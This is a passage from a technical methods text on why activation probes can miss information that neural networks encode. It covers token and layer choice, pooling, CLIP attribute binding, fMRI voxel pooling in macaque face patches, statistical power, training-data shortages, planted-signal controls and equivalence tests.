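Orgad and colleagues measured how the choice of token affects a probe's performance. They tested the base and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B on ten datasets. The models answered questions with no restriction on length, and the researchers marked each answer right or wrong by comparing it with the known answer. They then used a linear probe to predict the mark from a single activation vector.

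Earlier work had mostly probed the last token of the answer or the last token of the prompt. Orgad and colleagues added the exact answer tokens, defined as the tokens that, if altered, would change whether the answer is correct. In the Connecticut example, these are the tokens of "Hartford". They had an instruction-tuned model pick out these tokens after showing it a few examples. They chose the best layer for each token separately, using validation data.

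The scores below are AUROC, where 0.5 is chance, and come from the instruction-tuned models. TriviaQA consists of trivia questions, and Winobias consists of questions about which person a pronoun refers to.

| Token that the probe reads | Mistral: TriviaQA | Mistral: Winobias | Mistral: Math | Llama: TriviaQA | Llama: Winobias | Llama: Math |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of question | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
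| Second-last token of answer | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| Last token of answer | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.82 |
| Exact answer | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

The exact answer token scores highest in every case, with a margin over the next best token of between 0.02 (Llama on TriviaQA) and 0.18 (Mistral on Math). The other tokens all score above chance, so the older practice made the signal look weaker than it was. This matters most to a researcher who has set a threshold of, say, 0.8.

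A simpler method in the same experiments did go from chance to a clear signal. It needs no training and scores an answer by the lowest logit (the model's raw score for a token) among its tokens. For Mistral on Math, this gave 0.51 over the whole answer and 0.71 over the exact answer tokens alone. Presumably, a low logit on some incidental word had been hiding the low logits that mattered. On Winobias, the same restriction lowered the result from 0.59 to 0.53, so it doesn't always help.

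Orgad and colleagues also mapped probe scores over all layers and tokens. Probes on the middle and later layers usually scored best. The signal was strong immediately after the prompt, weakened as the model generated its response, peaked at the exact answer and rose again towards the end, though by less. Someone who probed only the tokens between the prompt and the exact answer would have seen the signal fade.

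They call the last prompt token inherently inaccurate for this task because it comes before the answer, and random sampling can produce both right and wrong answers from the same prompt. This objection is fair in general, but in these experiments the models always chose their most probable next token, so the prompt determined the answer and whether it was correct. The mutual information with correctness was therefore already present at the end of the question. The 0.72 on Math reflects how little of that information the network had made linearly readable before it computed the answer.

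### Where the signal at the answer comes from

Some of the advantage of probing the exact answer token could come from the answer alone. A probe at "Hartford" might learn which sorts of answer tend to be right, regardless of the question. In a January 2026 follow-up, *Two Pathways to Truthfulness*, Luo, Peng and colleagues tested this by blocking the flow of information between tokens.

They used 12 models and four question-answering datasets, and a technique called attention knockout. For a probe at layer k, they set to zero all attention from later tokens to the key words of the question, in every layer up to k. The vector at the answer then forms without direct access to those words. They sorted the examples by whether the probe changed its verdict:

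- *question-anchored*, if the verdict flipped, so that the signal had depended on information flowing from the question;
- *answer-anchored*, if it stayed the same.

The probe's probabilities shifted a lot in the question-anchored group and hardly at all in the answer-anchored group. This is partly true by construction, since the researchers defined the groups by whether the verdict flipped, and an example near the decision threshold flips easily. Their other tests are better evidence. Blocking randomly chosen question words had a negligible effect. Swapping in the key words of a different question, which made a correct answer wrong, flipped the probe's verdict much more often for question-anchored examples. When the researchers deleted the question and ran the model on its answer alone, the verdicts on answer-anchored examples barely moved.

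Question-anchored examples tended to involve well-known people and things, and the models answered them more accurately. Answer-anchored examples tended to involve obscure facts. So a researcher who runs a model on answers without their questions to save storage will lose the signal mainly for facts that the model knows well, even when reading the recommended token. A single probe has to compromise between the two groups, and Luo and colleagues found that methods which treat them differently, including a mixture of specialised probes, improved detection by up to 10% in AUROC.

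### Facts that a model can recite but a probe cannot find

When a probe reads an exact answer token, the model has already generated the answer. To find out whether a model has memorised someone's employer, a researcher might instead feed it the person's name and probe the last token. In *Physics of Language Models: Part 3.1*, Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li (2023) showed that this method can fail to detect a fact the model has certainly stored.

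One study trained language models on biographies of 100,000 invented people, with facts such as birth date, university and employer. It then fine-tuned the models to answer questions about half of the people and tested them on the other half. When the training data had only one biography per person, the models could reproduce the text but answered almost no questions about the second half correctly. When the training data reworded each biography several times and shuffled its sentences, the models answered most of these questions correctly.

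The probes followed the same pattern. They were nearly linear, combining a linear classifier on the last layer with a small trainable adjustment to the input embeddings. Given only a name, they recovered the facts from models trained on varied biographies of each person, but failed on models trained on only one biography per person. When probes were applied at positions inside the biography, a fact in the single-biography models tended to become readable only shortly before the text stated it. These models had apparently tied the employer to the preceding sentences instead of to the name.

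The failed probes correctly indicated that the employer was not encoded at the name token. They also predicted the models' behaviour, since a model that cannot retrieve the employer from the name cannot answer a question about it. But they do not show that the models never learned the fact, which was stored in the weights and entered the activations when the models read the right lead-in. A probe reads activations, so it can find stored knowledge only if the prompt brings it into them. For memorised text, the prompt to try is the original wording up to the word before the fact.

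### What an average removes

Averaging activations over tokens avoids having to choose one. It works if the property affects most of the tokens, but if only one carries the signal, averaging can dilute it so much that the probe misses it.

Suppose that two classes lie three standard deviations apart along some direction at one token and do not differ at the other 99. A probe on the right token would be 93% accurate. Averaging the activations over all 100 tokens shrinks the gap to a hundredth of its size. If the noise is independent from token to token, averaging shrinks it only to a tenth, so the classes end up 0.3 standard deviations apart and accuracy falls to 56%. If all the tokens share the same noise, averaging does not reduce it, and accuracy falls below 51%.

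Averaging activations across tokens can cancel a signal completely. If a class raises a component at one token and lowers it by the same amount at another, the average is the same for both classes, and no probe can recover the difference from it. More data would not help, as it would if averaging had only diluted the signal.

### When the comparison is at fault

CLIP matches images with captions by comparing a vector for each. Given an image of an orange square and a blue triangle, it often scores the caption with the colours swapped above the correct one. Researchers described it as a bag-of-words model, meaning that it represents attributes and objects but not which attribute belongs to which object.

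Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves Like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-Modally but Not Uni-Modally*, first reproduced the failure. CLIP chose the right caption over the swapped one 56%, 51% and 50% of the time on three sets of artificial images. They then trained separate linear probes on the image vectors and the caption vectors, with one probe for each kind of object. The probe for cubes, for example, predicted the cube's colour. They kept each combination of colour and object in a single split, so a probe could not succeed by memorising red cubes.

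On the same three datasets, the probes reached 95% to 99% on images and 99% to 100% on captions. Random guessing would score 12% or 25%, depending on the dataset, but this baseline is too low. If an encoder represented only which two colours were present, a probe could still be right half the time by picking one of them. Koishigarina and colleagues therefore trained control encoders to recognise attributes without linking them to objects. Probes on these controls scored 66% for images, far below the original 96%, and 85% for captions, which is closer to the original 100%.

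Why did the caption test miss all this? CLIP scores a pair by the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. For vectors of length 1, that is

score = image vector · caption vector

which is a linear probe on the image vector, with the caption vector supplying the weights. Choosing between two captions amounts to projecting the image onto the difference between them. The image vector did contain directions that separate an orange square from a blue one, as the trained probes showed, but the difference between the captions pointed elsewhere. CLIP's test score was the score of one badly aimed probe.

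Koishigarina and colleagues applied a single matrix A to the caption embedding, so the score became image · (A × caption). They trained A with swapped captions as wrong answers and kept both encoders frozen. Matching improved markedly on both photographs and artificial scenes. If the encoders had discarded the information about which attribute belongs to which object, no matrix applied to their output could have restored it. The result does not rule out CLIP's other reported failures.

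### Masked autoencoders: pooling or nonlinearity?

CLIP's case is easy to diagnose because the fix was linear and acted on the same vectors. Masked autoencoders (MAEs) are harder. Kaiming He and colleagues (2021) found in *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* that a linear probe on a large MAE classified 73.5% of ImageNet photographs correctly. A rival model, MoCo v3, did better under linear probing, but MAE did better when the researchers also retrained the last few layers of each network.

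Retraining only the last of MAE's blocks raised its accuracy from 73.5% to 81.0%. Retraining only the MLP half of that block gave 79.1%, so 5.6 of the 7.5 points required no change to how patches exchange information. Kaiming He and colleagues compare retraining the MLP half to adding an MLP head, and conclude that MAE's features are strong but less linearly separable. If they are right, the linear probe failed because the information was encoded nonlinearly, as in the cases described earlier.

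Later work puts more weight on pooling. According to Bill Psomas and colleagues (2025), in *Attention, Please! Revisiting Attentive Probing Through the Lens of Efficiency*, linear probing underrates models like MAE because they spread their information over the patch tokens. An ordinary linear probe reads one summary vector, which may be a special token or the plain average. An attentive probe learns which patches to read. In its simplest form, it has one trainable query vector q and gives patch i, with activation vector hᵢ, the weight

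αᵢ = exp(q·hᵢ) / sum over j of exp(q·hⱼ)

The probe then passes the weighted average of the patches to a linear classifier. The weights depend on the activations, so the probe as a whole is not linear. But it has no hidden layer, and once the weights are set, it can only combine the patch activations linearly.

The two explanations, pooling and nonlinearity, overlap. An MLP that acts on every patch before the average can learn to suppress the uninformative ones, which is a kind of pooling. A researcher can separate the explanations by testing each combination of a plain or attentive average followed by a linear classifier or an MLP, all on the same frozen activations. An MLP after a plain average cannot restore anything the average removed, so a gain from only replacing the linear classifier with an MLP points to nonlinearity. If the attentive average with a linear classifier closes the gap,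 pooling was most of the problem. Retraining part of the network, as He and colleagues did, changes too much at once to separate the two.

### A test with known ground truth: faces in the macaque brain

With artificial networks, a critic can always reply that the network might not have encoded the property at all. In one case from neuroscience, researchers had already read the property from individual neurons. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood flow in small cubes of brain called voxels, each containing many thousands of neurons. In multivariate pattern analysis, researchers train a classifier to predict what someone is looking at from the pattern across voxels. This is a form of probing in which the signals from the neurons in each voxel are unavoidably pooled.

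Dubois, de Berker and Tsao (2015), in *Single-Unit Recordings in the Macaque Face Patch System Reveal Limitations of fMRI MVPA*, compared voxels with single neurons in the face patches, a set of areas in the macaque's temporal lobe that respond to faces. Both kinds of data revealed the angle of a face in every patch. Neurons in the anterior patches also clearly revealed whose face it was, but the voxel patterns did not. The contrast was sharpest in a patch called AL, whose neurons carry both identity and angle.

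*Studying Conscious and Unconscious Vision with fMRI*, a doctoral thesis (Dubois, 2013), reports an earlier version of the study, with two scanned monkeys. The images were 20 photographs of four men, each from five angles. Linear classifiers with the same labels were used for neurons and voxels. They identified the men almost perfectly from 159 neurons in AM, the most anterior patch, but did no better than chance from AM voxels in either monkey. Enlarging the patch, shrinking it or selecting voxels made no difference. The thesis discusses the possible causes of this failure.

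Dubois considered three explanations:

- *Noise.* The signal was generally weaker in the anterior patches. But AM in one monkey had about the same signal-to-noise ratio as two patches in the other monkey, where the classifier could read the angle.
- *Sparseness.* If very few neurons respond to a given face, blood flow may barely change. But in AL the code for identity was no sparser than the code for angle.
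- *Clustering.* In AL, neurons within a millimetre of each other tended to prefer the same angle. They showed no such agreement about identity.

Clustering is the explanation that fits. If one neuron fires 10 times for man A and 2 times for man B, and its neighbour does the reverse, either neuron's firing distinguishes the men, but their sum is 12 for both. If neurons with the same preference sit together, some voxels respond more to A and others to B, so the pattern across voxels still distinguishes the men. The scanner's voxels were a millimetre across, and each held 20,000 to 30,000 neurons by the thesis's figure for cortex.

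Angle served as a positive control here, since the same classifier could detect it using the same scans and patches. The thesis also reports a null result without a successful positive control. A second fMRI method, which looks for a weaker response when a stimulus repeats, found no consistent effect of identity or angle. Since it missed angle, which was certainly there, its failure to find identity was not evidence that identity was absent. Dubois suspected that the experiment was too small.

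The comparison is imperfect because the neurons in the thesis came mostly from different animals than the scans, and from recordings spread over years. Neuroskeptic reports in the *Discover* article *Single-Unit Recordings Reveal Limitations of fMRI MVPA?* that the researchers in the published study scanned five monkeys and recorded from four, with only one animal in both groups. The face patches are very similar from one macaque to the next, so the use of different animals probably doesn't overturn the result. Neuroskeptic compares the scanner to a person with poor eyesight who can see a pile of sand but not the same grains scattered over a surface, and finds the outcome "not really that surprising". It may not be surprising, but researchers rarely have recordings from neurons to check the scans against.

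Two weeks later, Axelrod and Yovel (2015) reported in *Successful Decoding of Famous Faces in the Fusiform Face Area* that fMRI could read facial identity in humans. They showed 17 people photographs of two Israeli politicians, Benjamin Netanyahu and Shimon Peres. The average response of each face area was about the same for both men, but a classifier could distinguish them using the pattern across voxels in the right fusiform face area, on the underside of the temporal lobe. When five of the participants came back three and a half years later to look at Leonardo DiCaprio and Brad Pitt, the classifier was right about 60% of the time, against 50% for guessing.

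That score is modest, and the study does not show a code for identity that holds across angles, because the faces were all within about 10 degrees of frontal. The result also depended on how many voxels the classifier used. It was not significant with the 10 most face-selective voxels (p = 0.08), but it was with 20 (p < 0.001), and it grew stronger up to 50. The classifier did not detect identity in the face area of the anterior temporal lobe, which may correspond to the macaque's AM. Axelrod and Yovel allow that identity information may be absent there, but they also mention the low signal-to-noise ratio, and their scans did not cover the more anterior regions where others had found it.

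A null result from pooled activations is a reason to test the activations separately, since researchers working on a neural network usually have all of them and chose to average them. Brain scans don't allow this, because each voxel combines signals from many neurons that can't be separated after the scan.

### A search over layers, tokens and summaries

The search for the right position can start from the text, because in many tasks the researcher knows which token first settles the property, such as the second number in an addition. A probe that succeeds on earlier tokens has found a shortcut, so those tokens are a useful negative control. From the settling token onwards, naming positions by their role helps, because the fortieth token differs from one response to the next. Reasonable candidates are the last token of the subject, the end of the question, the token just before the answer,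 the exact answer, the token after it and the end of the response.

Probing six roles at every fourth layer of a 32-layer model takes 48 probes, instead of 6,400 with one for each vector. If any probe beats its baseline, the researcher can try every layer nearby. The researcher should choose the best layer separately for each role, as Orgad and colleagues did, and use different data for the final test. Each position also needs a positive control, such as the identity of the current word. If the probe can't decode the control, the problem is in the extraction or the training, and a null result for the property is little evidence that the property isn't encoded there.

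If no single position works, the signal may be spread over several of them, or sit at a token whose place varies. The choice of summary then matters:

| Summary of T token vectors | Works well when | Can lose the signal because |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | The property affects most tokens | One informative token shrinks to 1/T, and opposite signs cancel |
| Largest value of each component | A few tokens have unusually high values | It drops low values and mixes components from different tokens |
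| Last token | Attention has already gathered the property there | The network may have had no reason to copy it |
| Attentive average | The informative tokens share features that a query can pick out | The query needs training data of its own |
| All vectors side by side | Each position has the same role in every example | The probe has T times as many weights to fit |

Concatenating the vectors discards no information, but with 200 tokens of 4,096 numbers each, a linear probe has about 819,000 weights. Using only the vectors for the six named roles reduces that to about 25,000, which is still a lot to fit with a few thousand examples.

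When the search finds a signal, attention knockout can show where it came from. The method involves blocking attention from the probed position to one group of tokens at a time, with randomly chosen tokens as a control. This helps distinguish a property the network computed at that position from one it copied there. If blocking attention to the answer tokens removes the signal at the end of a response, the answer tokens are probably the better place to probe.

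## Too little data, poor training and misleading baselines

A probe can fail even with the right activations, labels and probe family, because the experiment is too small or the training goes wrong. A shortage of test data is easy to confuse with a shortage of training data. A real but weak signal is hard to distinguish from chance when there are too few test examples. If there are too few training examples, the probe doesn't learn the direction that carries the signal, and a larger test set only gives a more precise estimate of its poor performance.

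### Too few test examples

Suppose a probe for a balanced yes-or-no property has a true accuracy of 53% on new inputs. The number of test items needed to distinguish this from guessing depends on the desired statistical power, the probability that an experiment detects an effect of a given size if the effect exists. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card et al., 2020) gives 80% as the usual minimum.

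On n items, the accuracy of a guessing probe varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5/√n. A two-sided test at the 5% level therefore counts a score above 0.5 + 1.96 × 0.5/√n as significant. The 53% probe's accuracy has a standard deviation of 0.499/√n, and it clears the threshold 80% of the time if 0.53 lies 0.84 of these standard deviations above it. Together, the two conditions give

0.03 = (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × 0.499) / √n

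so n is about 2,200. The same calculation for other accuracies gives:

| True accuracy | Test items for 80% power |
|---|---|
| 51% | 19,600 |
| 53% | 2,200 |
| 55% | 780 |
| 60% | 190 |
| 70% | 47 |

With 200 test items, the 95% interval extends about 7 points either way, so an observed 53% is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from 46% to 60%. Only scores of about 57% or more are significant, so an experiment of this size would detect a probe with a true accuracy of 53% only about one time in eight, and would then overestimate its accuracy by at least four points. The problem is worse with very small datasets. *Promises, Pitfalls, and Basic Guidelines for Applying Machine Learning Classifiers* reports Combrisson and Jerbi's finding that classifiers trained on such datasets can reach 70% on two classes even when the labels are uninformative.

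For designs with no simple formula for power, Card and colleagues recommend simulation. The researcher assumes an effect, generates thousands of artificial test sets that contain it, runs the planned test on each and counts how often it detects the effect. They advise against calculating power afterwards from the observed effect, because a disappointing score would then always imply low power, whatever the true effect.

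When a probe and a baseline classify the same items, only the items that one gets right and the other gets wrong help show which is more accurate. Suppose that, out of 200 items, only the probe is right on 30 and only the baseline is right on 20. McNemar's test, the standard test for this comparison, gives a statistic of (30 − 20)²/(30 + 20) = 2, which is below the 5% significance threshold of 3.84. The probe's five-point lead could easily be due to chance.

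Cross-validation, which tests each example with a probe trained on others, makes good use of a small dataset but makes chance results vary more. Hai and Li (*When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, 2026) trained probes on pure noise and found that the AUROC varied 1.17 to 1.31 times as much as the usual formula predicts. They therefore multiply the standard deviation by 1.4, which nearly doubles the number of examples needed. They also found that treating five random re-splits of the same data as five independent experiments produced false positives 22% to 37% of the time instead of 5%.

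A test set can also be effectively small because most of its items contain no information about the property. Hai and Li probed six language models for demographic groups, such as men and women, using sentences that named a group and neutral sentences with random labels. The AUROC was 1.000 for all 24 combinations of model and type of group when every sentence named a group, but fell to between 0.67 and 0.73 when only 30% did.

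Most of that drop is unavoidable. If a fraction α of the sentences name a group and the groups are far apart, the best probe ranks a random positive sentence above a random negative one unless both are neutral, when it has to guess. The highest possible AUROC is therefore

1 − (1 − α)²/2

For α = 0.3 this maximum is 0.755, and even a nonlinear probe cannot exceed it, since the neutral sentences contain nothing it could use. If one sentence in twenty names a group, the maximum is 0.549. Detecting an effect that small with 80% power takes about 870 test sentences by Hai and Li's formula, or about 1,700 with cross-validation. They recommend reporting a null result from a smaller experiment as "underpowered", not as evidence that the model is unbiased.

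### Too few training examples

A shortage of training examples lowers the probe's true accuracy, as one can calculate for a simple case. Suppose the vectors in two classes have d = 4,096 components. Within each class, the components are independent and normally distributed with variance 1, and the two class means are 2 apart. Someone who knew the means could achieve the highest possible accuracy by assigning each vector to the nearer one. Each mean is one standard deviation from the midpoint, so this would be right Φ(1) ≈ 84% of the time, where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.

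A nearest-mean probe has to estimate the means from n training examples per class. Call the sample means m₁ and m₀. The probe's score for a new vector x is

s = w · (x − midpoint), where w = m₁ − m₀

and the midpoint is halfway between m₁ and m₀. A positive score means class 1. Three steps give the expected accuracy:

- Each component of a sample mean has an error variance of 1/n, so each component of w has an error variance of 2/n. Across all d components, the squared length of w averages 2² + 2d/n.
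- A vector from class 1 lies, on average, half of the true difference away from the midpoint. The errors in w average out, so the mean score is 2²/2 = 2.
- The noise in x spreads the score around that mean with a standard deviation equal to the length of w, which is about √(4 + 2d/n).

The accuracy is therefore

accuracy ≈ Φ(2 / √(4 + 2d/n))

| Training examples per class | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|
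| 10 | 53% |
| 100 | 59% |
| 1,000 | 72% |
| 10,000 | 82% |
| Unlimited | 84% |

For classes of equal size, the formula matches a theorem in Fan and Fan (2008), *High-dimensional classification using features annealed independence rules*. It assumes many dimensions and ignores small random errors in the threshold. It is only a rough guide for real activations, which vary far more in some directions than in others. But the mechanism is general. The useful difference lies along one direction, while all 4,096 components add errors to w.

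With 100 examples per class, the same probe classifies its training data almost perfectly. Each training vector is included in its own class's sample mean, so its noise is partly aligned with w. This moves its score further from zero by d/n, or about 41, while the standard deviation is only 9.3. Training accuracy would be almost as high if the two classes had identical means, so a large gap between training and test scores doesn't show whether the signal is missing or the probe hasn't learned it yet.

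The two shortages can combine. If the researcher tests this 59%-accurate probe on 100 items, the result will be non-significant about six times in ten, even though the best possible probe is 84% accurate.

A small training set is mainly a problem for detecting weak or subtle properties. For class means a distance Δ apart, the accuracy formula becomes Φ(Δ² / (2√(Δ² + 2d/n))). With Δ = 8 and 100 examples per class, accuracy is more than 99%.

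Reducing the number of dimensions also helps, provided the useful direction is kept. If 100 dimensions retained the whole difference between the means, 100 examples per class would give 79% accuracy instead of 59%. Fan and Fan simulated 4,500 features, of which about 90 differed between the classes, with 30 training examples per class. A classifier that used every feature was wrong 25.2% of the time. With only the most promising features, usually about 30, selected by a rule from the training data, the error fell to 1.5%. Neuroscientists have the same difficulty when they record many neurons over few trials, and *Targeted dimensionality reduction enables reliable estimation of neural population coding accuracy* proposes a similar remedy.

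Feature selection has been less useful with language models. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation vector as a combination of a few learned features. They hoped that probes on these features would need fewer examples. Across 113 classification datasets, with between 2 and 1,024 training examples, they found no meaningful average improvement at any training-set size over probes chosen from five ordinary methods.

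A more expressive probe usually makes a data shortage worse. Hai and Li found that with 300 examples, the MLP's AUROC was typically 0.015 below the linear probe's. The AUROC of a kernel classifier, another nonlinear method, was typically 0.068 below the linear probe's. The linear probe detected the property in 69 of 72 settings, the MLP in 53 and the kernel classifier in 46. An MLP's failure on a small dataset is therefore weak evidence against a nonlinear code.

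### Estimating the data requirement from a pilot

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *On the data requirements of probing*, propose a way to plan the size of an experiment. (They are a different group from the Zhu and colleagues who studied numbers.) Their method applies to comparisons, such as BERT against another encoder or a linear probe against an MLP. The researcher runs both on a small pilot dataset and takes the difference between the two accuracies. A result from learning theory bounds how far a trained probe's accuracy is likely to be from the best in its family. The recommended training set is large enough to keep that bound below half the observed difference, so that the ranking should not reverse. For a linear probe on BERT's 768-number vectors, their version of the bound works out at

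training examples ≈ 384 / (difference in accuracy)²

Zhu and colleagues tested this on four tasks: identifying a sentence's tense, its length, whether two neighbouring words had been swapped, and whether two clauses had been swapped. Their training sets ranged from 128 to 32,768 examples per class where the task allowed it, and each test set was a quarter of the size. They estimated statistical power with the simulation method of Card and colleagues.

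| Comparison | Recommended training examples, over different pilot sizes | Training-set size at which power was sufficient |
|---|---|---|
| BERT and a damaged BERT, swapped words | 17,331 to 49,647 | 1,024 |
| BERT and averaged GloVe word vectors, tense | 158,315 to 4,600,037 | 16,384 |
| Linear and MLP probes on BERT, sentence length | 40,001 to 148,437 | 12,288 |
| Linear and MLP probes on BERT, swapped words | 801,472 to 7,757,460 | Not reached at 65,536 |

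Whenever there was a difference to detect, the recommended size gave at least 80% power, but it was often ten or more times larger than necessary. It was also unstable. The 4.6 million figure came from one pilot in which a few badly trained probes had shrunk the difference to 0.9 points.

The recommendations are best treated as a rule of thumb, because the calculation behind them undercounts the possible probes. A linear probe here has 769 weights, each with 2³² possible values, so there are (2³²)⁷⁶⁹ possible probes, but Zhu and colleagues use 2³² × 769. With the correct count, the recommendation for the smallest pilot in the table's first row would be about 7.9 million training examples instead of 22,263. The measured power, rather than the theorem, therefore supports the recommended sizes.

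The method is also limited for failed probes because the recommended size grows without limit as the observed difference approaches zero. Zhu and colleagues say such a comparison may have "collapsed", meaning there is no difference to find, and suggest repeating the pilot to check. But a small difference that recurs may also be real, and only the researcher can decide how small a difference would matter.

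### Faults in training and labels

Most probes are trained with a penalty on large weights to limit overfitting. If the penalty is too strong, the weights shrink until every input gets nearly the same probability, and the loss stays close to that of a constant guess, even on the training data. If 58% of the examples belong to one class, the tiny weights cannot outweigh the probe's constant term, and the probe always predicts that class. The typical symptom is a good AUROC alongside chance-level loss and balanced accuracy, because the scores may still be in the right order. The remedy is to try penalties across several orders of magnitude and choose one on validation data. An overly strong penalty on the weights' absolute values is harder to spot, because it can set every weight to exactly zero and bring the AUROC down to 0.5 as well.

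Failed optimisation often produces a probe that gives every input the same label. Zhu and colleagues saw this with one type of probe, which usually scored exactly 0.5 until they varied its size. Scores that vary widely between random seeds are another sign of failed optimisation. A quick check is to turn off the regularisation penalty and train on 20 examples with random labels. A linear probe on a vector of 4,096 numbers can almost always fit these perfectly, so if it doesn't, the training code or its settings are at fault.

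Class imbalance can inflate plain accuracy, leaving it high while balanced accuracy is near 50%. It also makes a test set less informative than its size suggests. With 50 positive and 950 negative test items, balanced accuracy is about as uncertain as it would be with 190 items split evenly between the classes. Kantamneni and colleagues varied the share of positive examples from 5% to 95% and used AUROC because it does not depend on the probe's threshold.

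Label noise pulls every score towards chance. If a random fraction η of the test labels are wrong, a probe's lead over 50% shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2η. With 15% wrong labels, a true accuracy of 53% appears as 52.1%, and detecting that it is above chance takes twice as many items. Wrong labels in the training data shrink the difference between the class means by the same factor, so the probe also learns more slowly. The symptoms are a score that levels off below what the task should allow and confident "errors", many of which prove correct when checked by hand. Validation data with the same faults is unreliable for choosing between probes, so Kantamneni and colleagues fixed their methods in advance when they tested noisy labels.

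A score below chance can be luck, such as 45% on 200 items. A score too low to be luck may come from a feature that reverses on new data, as with the truth probes on negated statements, or from the way the data was split. Suppose the data consists of matched sentences, such as "He is a doctor" and "She is a doctor", and only one sentence from each pair is in the training set. A probe that memorises the context will give the test sentence its partner's label, which is always wrong. Hai and Li kept both members of a pair in the same fold to prevent this.

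Testing a probe by leaving out one example at a time can produce 0% accuracy. If the dataset is balanced between two classes, removing an example makes its class the smaller one in the training data, so a probe that always predicts the larger class is wrong every time.

### Learning curves

A learning curve shows how a probe's score on a fixed test set changes as the training set grows. In *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, Checkervarty (2026) plotted learning curves for probes that monitor chatbot conversations for high-stakes situations, harmful replies and replies that follow the user's instructions. Other language models wrote the training conversations, and each probe was trained on between 10 and 590 of them, with eight random draws at each size.

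To compare the curves, Checkervarty fitted the formula

A(n) = L + (U − L) / (1 + (n/m)^(−k))

where L is the starting level, U is the level the curve is approaching, and k controls its steepness. When n equals m, the probe has made half of its eventual gain. The median m was 22 examples for high-stakes situations and also for harmful replies, but 164 for instructions. With training data written to match the kinds of conversation in the test, reducing it from 590 to 80 examples cost the first two kinds of probe a few hundredths of AUROC, and the instruction probes up to 0.21. A researcher who stopped at 80 examples could have concluded that the model barely represents whether it followed an instruction.

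Checkervarty also trained the same kind of probe directly on the test distributions, using cross-validation. This gave a ceiling of about 0.98 for all three properties, so the signal was readable, and the instruction probes were weaker because they lacked suitable training data.

Sometimes a probe needs more varied training examples, not just more of them. When the prompt for generating the data did not describe the test conversations, the instruction probes still averaged only 0.71 after 590 examples. The instruction tests covered six kinds of conversation, including unjustified refusals and answers that contradicted a supplied document. For any one kind, a probe needed only about 11 examples of that kind to make half of its gain. But this learning transferred poorly. On real conversations, a probe trained on one kind scored a median of 0.59 on the others, compared with 0.87 for high-stakes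 situations. The instruction probes needed more data mainly because their training set had to cover every kind of conversation.

Plotting the training score beside the test score narrows down the cause of a failure:

| Training score | Test score as data grows | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Near perfect | Still rising | Too few training examples |
| Near perfect | At chance throughout | No signal that this probe family can read, or too small a range of sizes |
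| At chance | At chance throughout | Too strong a penalty, failed optimisation, or a form the family cannot read |
| Well above chance | Level, but below the ceiling | Noisy labels, or training examples of the wrong kinds |

The second row is the hardest to interpret. In the nearest-mean example, going from 10 to 30 examples per class raises the expected accuracy only from 53% to 55%. With 200 test items, the curve would look flat at chance over that range, although it eventually reaches 84%.

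### Planted signals

A planted signal is a positive control whose strength the researcher sets. The procedure uses the stored activations from the failed experiment:

1. Give the examples random labels, in the same proportions as the real ones.
2. Choose a direction, and shift the activations of one class along it by a known amount.
3. Run the complete pipeline, including the choice of penalty and the significance test.
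4. Repeat many times at several strengths, including zero, with new labels and directions.

The share of runs that detect the planted signal at each strength is the power of the whole experiment, which reflects any shortage of training or test data. The runs at zero strength give the false-positive rate, which is how Hai and Li discovered that their original test was too lenient. If the pipeline finds a planted signal of a given strength in 95 of 100 runs but does not find the real property, the property probably has no linear signal that strong. If it finds the planted signal in only 10 runs, the failure to find the property is very weak evidence against such a signal.

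Researchers need to measure the strength of a planted signal relative to how much the activations already vary along the chosen direction, because the same shift is easy to detect where they vary little and hard to detect where they vary a lot. It therefore helps to plant signals in both kinds of direction. The control also tests only whether the probe can find the form of signal that was planted, so a linear probe that finds a planted shift can still miss a circular code or a product of two features.

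In a related test, Zhu and colleagues added random noise to an encoder's vectors and measured how many test items they needed to detect the damage. For word vectors on the tense task, 1,024 items were enough when the noise had a variance of 0.1. When the variance was 0.03, they needed up to 16,384.

### From "not significant" to "no more than this much"

A non-significant result means the data are compatible with guessing, but they may be equally compatible with a useful signal, as with the interval from 46% to 60%. *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results* calls reading such a result as "no effect" a fundamental misinterpretation that persists despite repeated warnings. It suggests this is partly because researchers often need to show that an effect is negligible.

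An equivalence test checks whether any effect is too small to matter. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) describes the usual version, which uses two one-sided tests. The researcher first sets the smallest effect of interest, for instance 3 points of accuracy either side of 50%. They then test whether they can reject a true accuracy of 53% or more, and whether they can reject one of 47% or less. If they can reject both at the 5% level, any remaining effect is smaller than the one they set. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between 47% and 53%.

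Suppose a probe scores 51% where chance is 50%, and accuracy within 3 points of chance counts as equivalent to chance. With 200 test items, the 90% interval runs from 45.2% to 56.8%, so the result is neither significantly different from chance nor shown to be equivalent to it. With 2,000 items, the interval runs from 49.2% to 52.8%, which supports equivalence. With 20,000 items, the same score would be significantly above chance and still equivalent to it, because the signal would be real but too small to matter. If the true accuracy is exactly 50%, showing equivalence with 80% power takes about 2,400 items.

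No statistical test can show that an effect is exactly zero, as *Making 'null effects' informative* points out, so the choice of bound matters. In medicine, the bound can come from patients. In the article's example, 9 millimetres on a 100-millimetre back pain scale is the smallest change that patients describe as feeling "slightly better". For a probe, the bound could be the accuracy at which a monitor becomes worth using, or the lead over a baseline that would change the study's conclusion. The researcher should set the bound before seeing the score.

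An equivalence test on accuracy puts a bound only on the accuracy of the trained probe. In the nearest-mean example with 100 training examples per class, an enormous test set would establish that the trained probe's accuracy is no more than 60%, but other linear probes can exceed that, and the best one reaches 84%. Extending the claim to the whole probe family requires a learning curve that has levelled off or a planted signal that the same pipeline reliably detects.

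### When the baseline hides a signal

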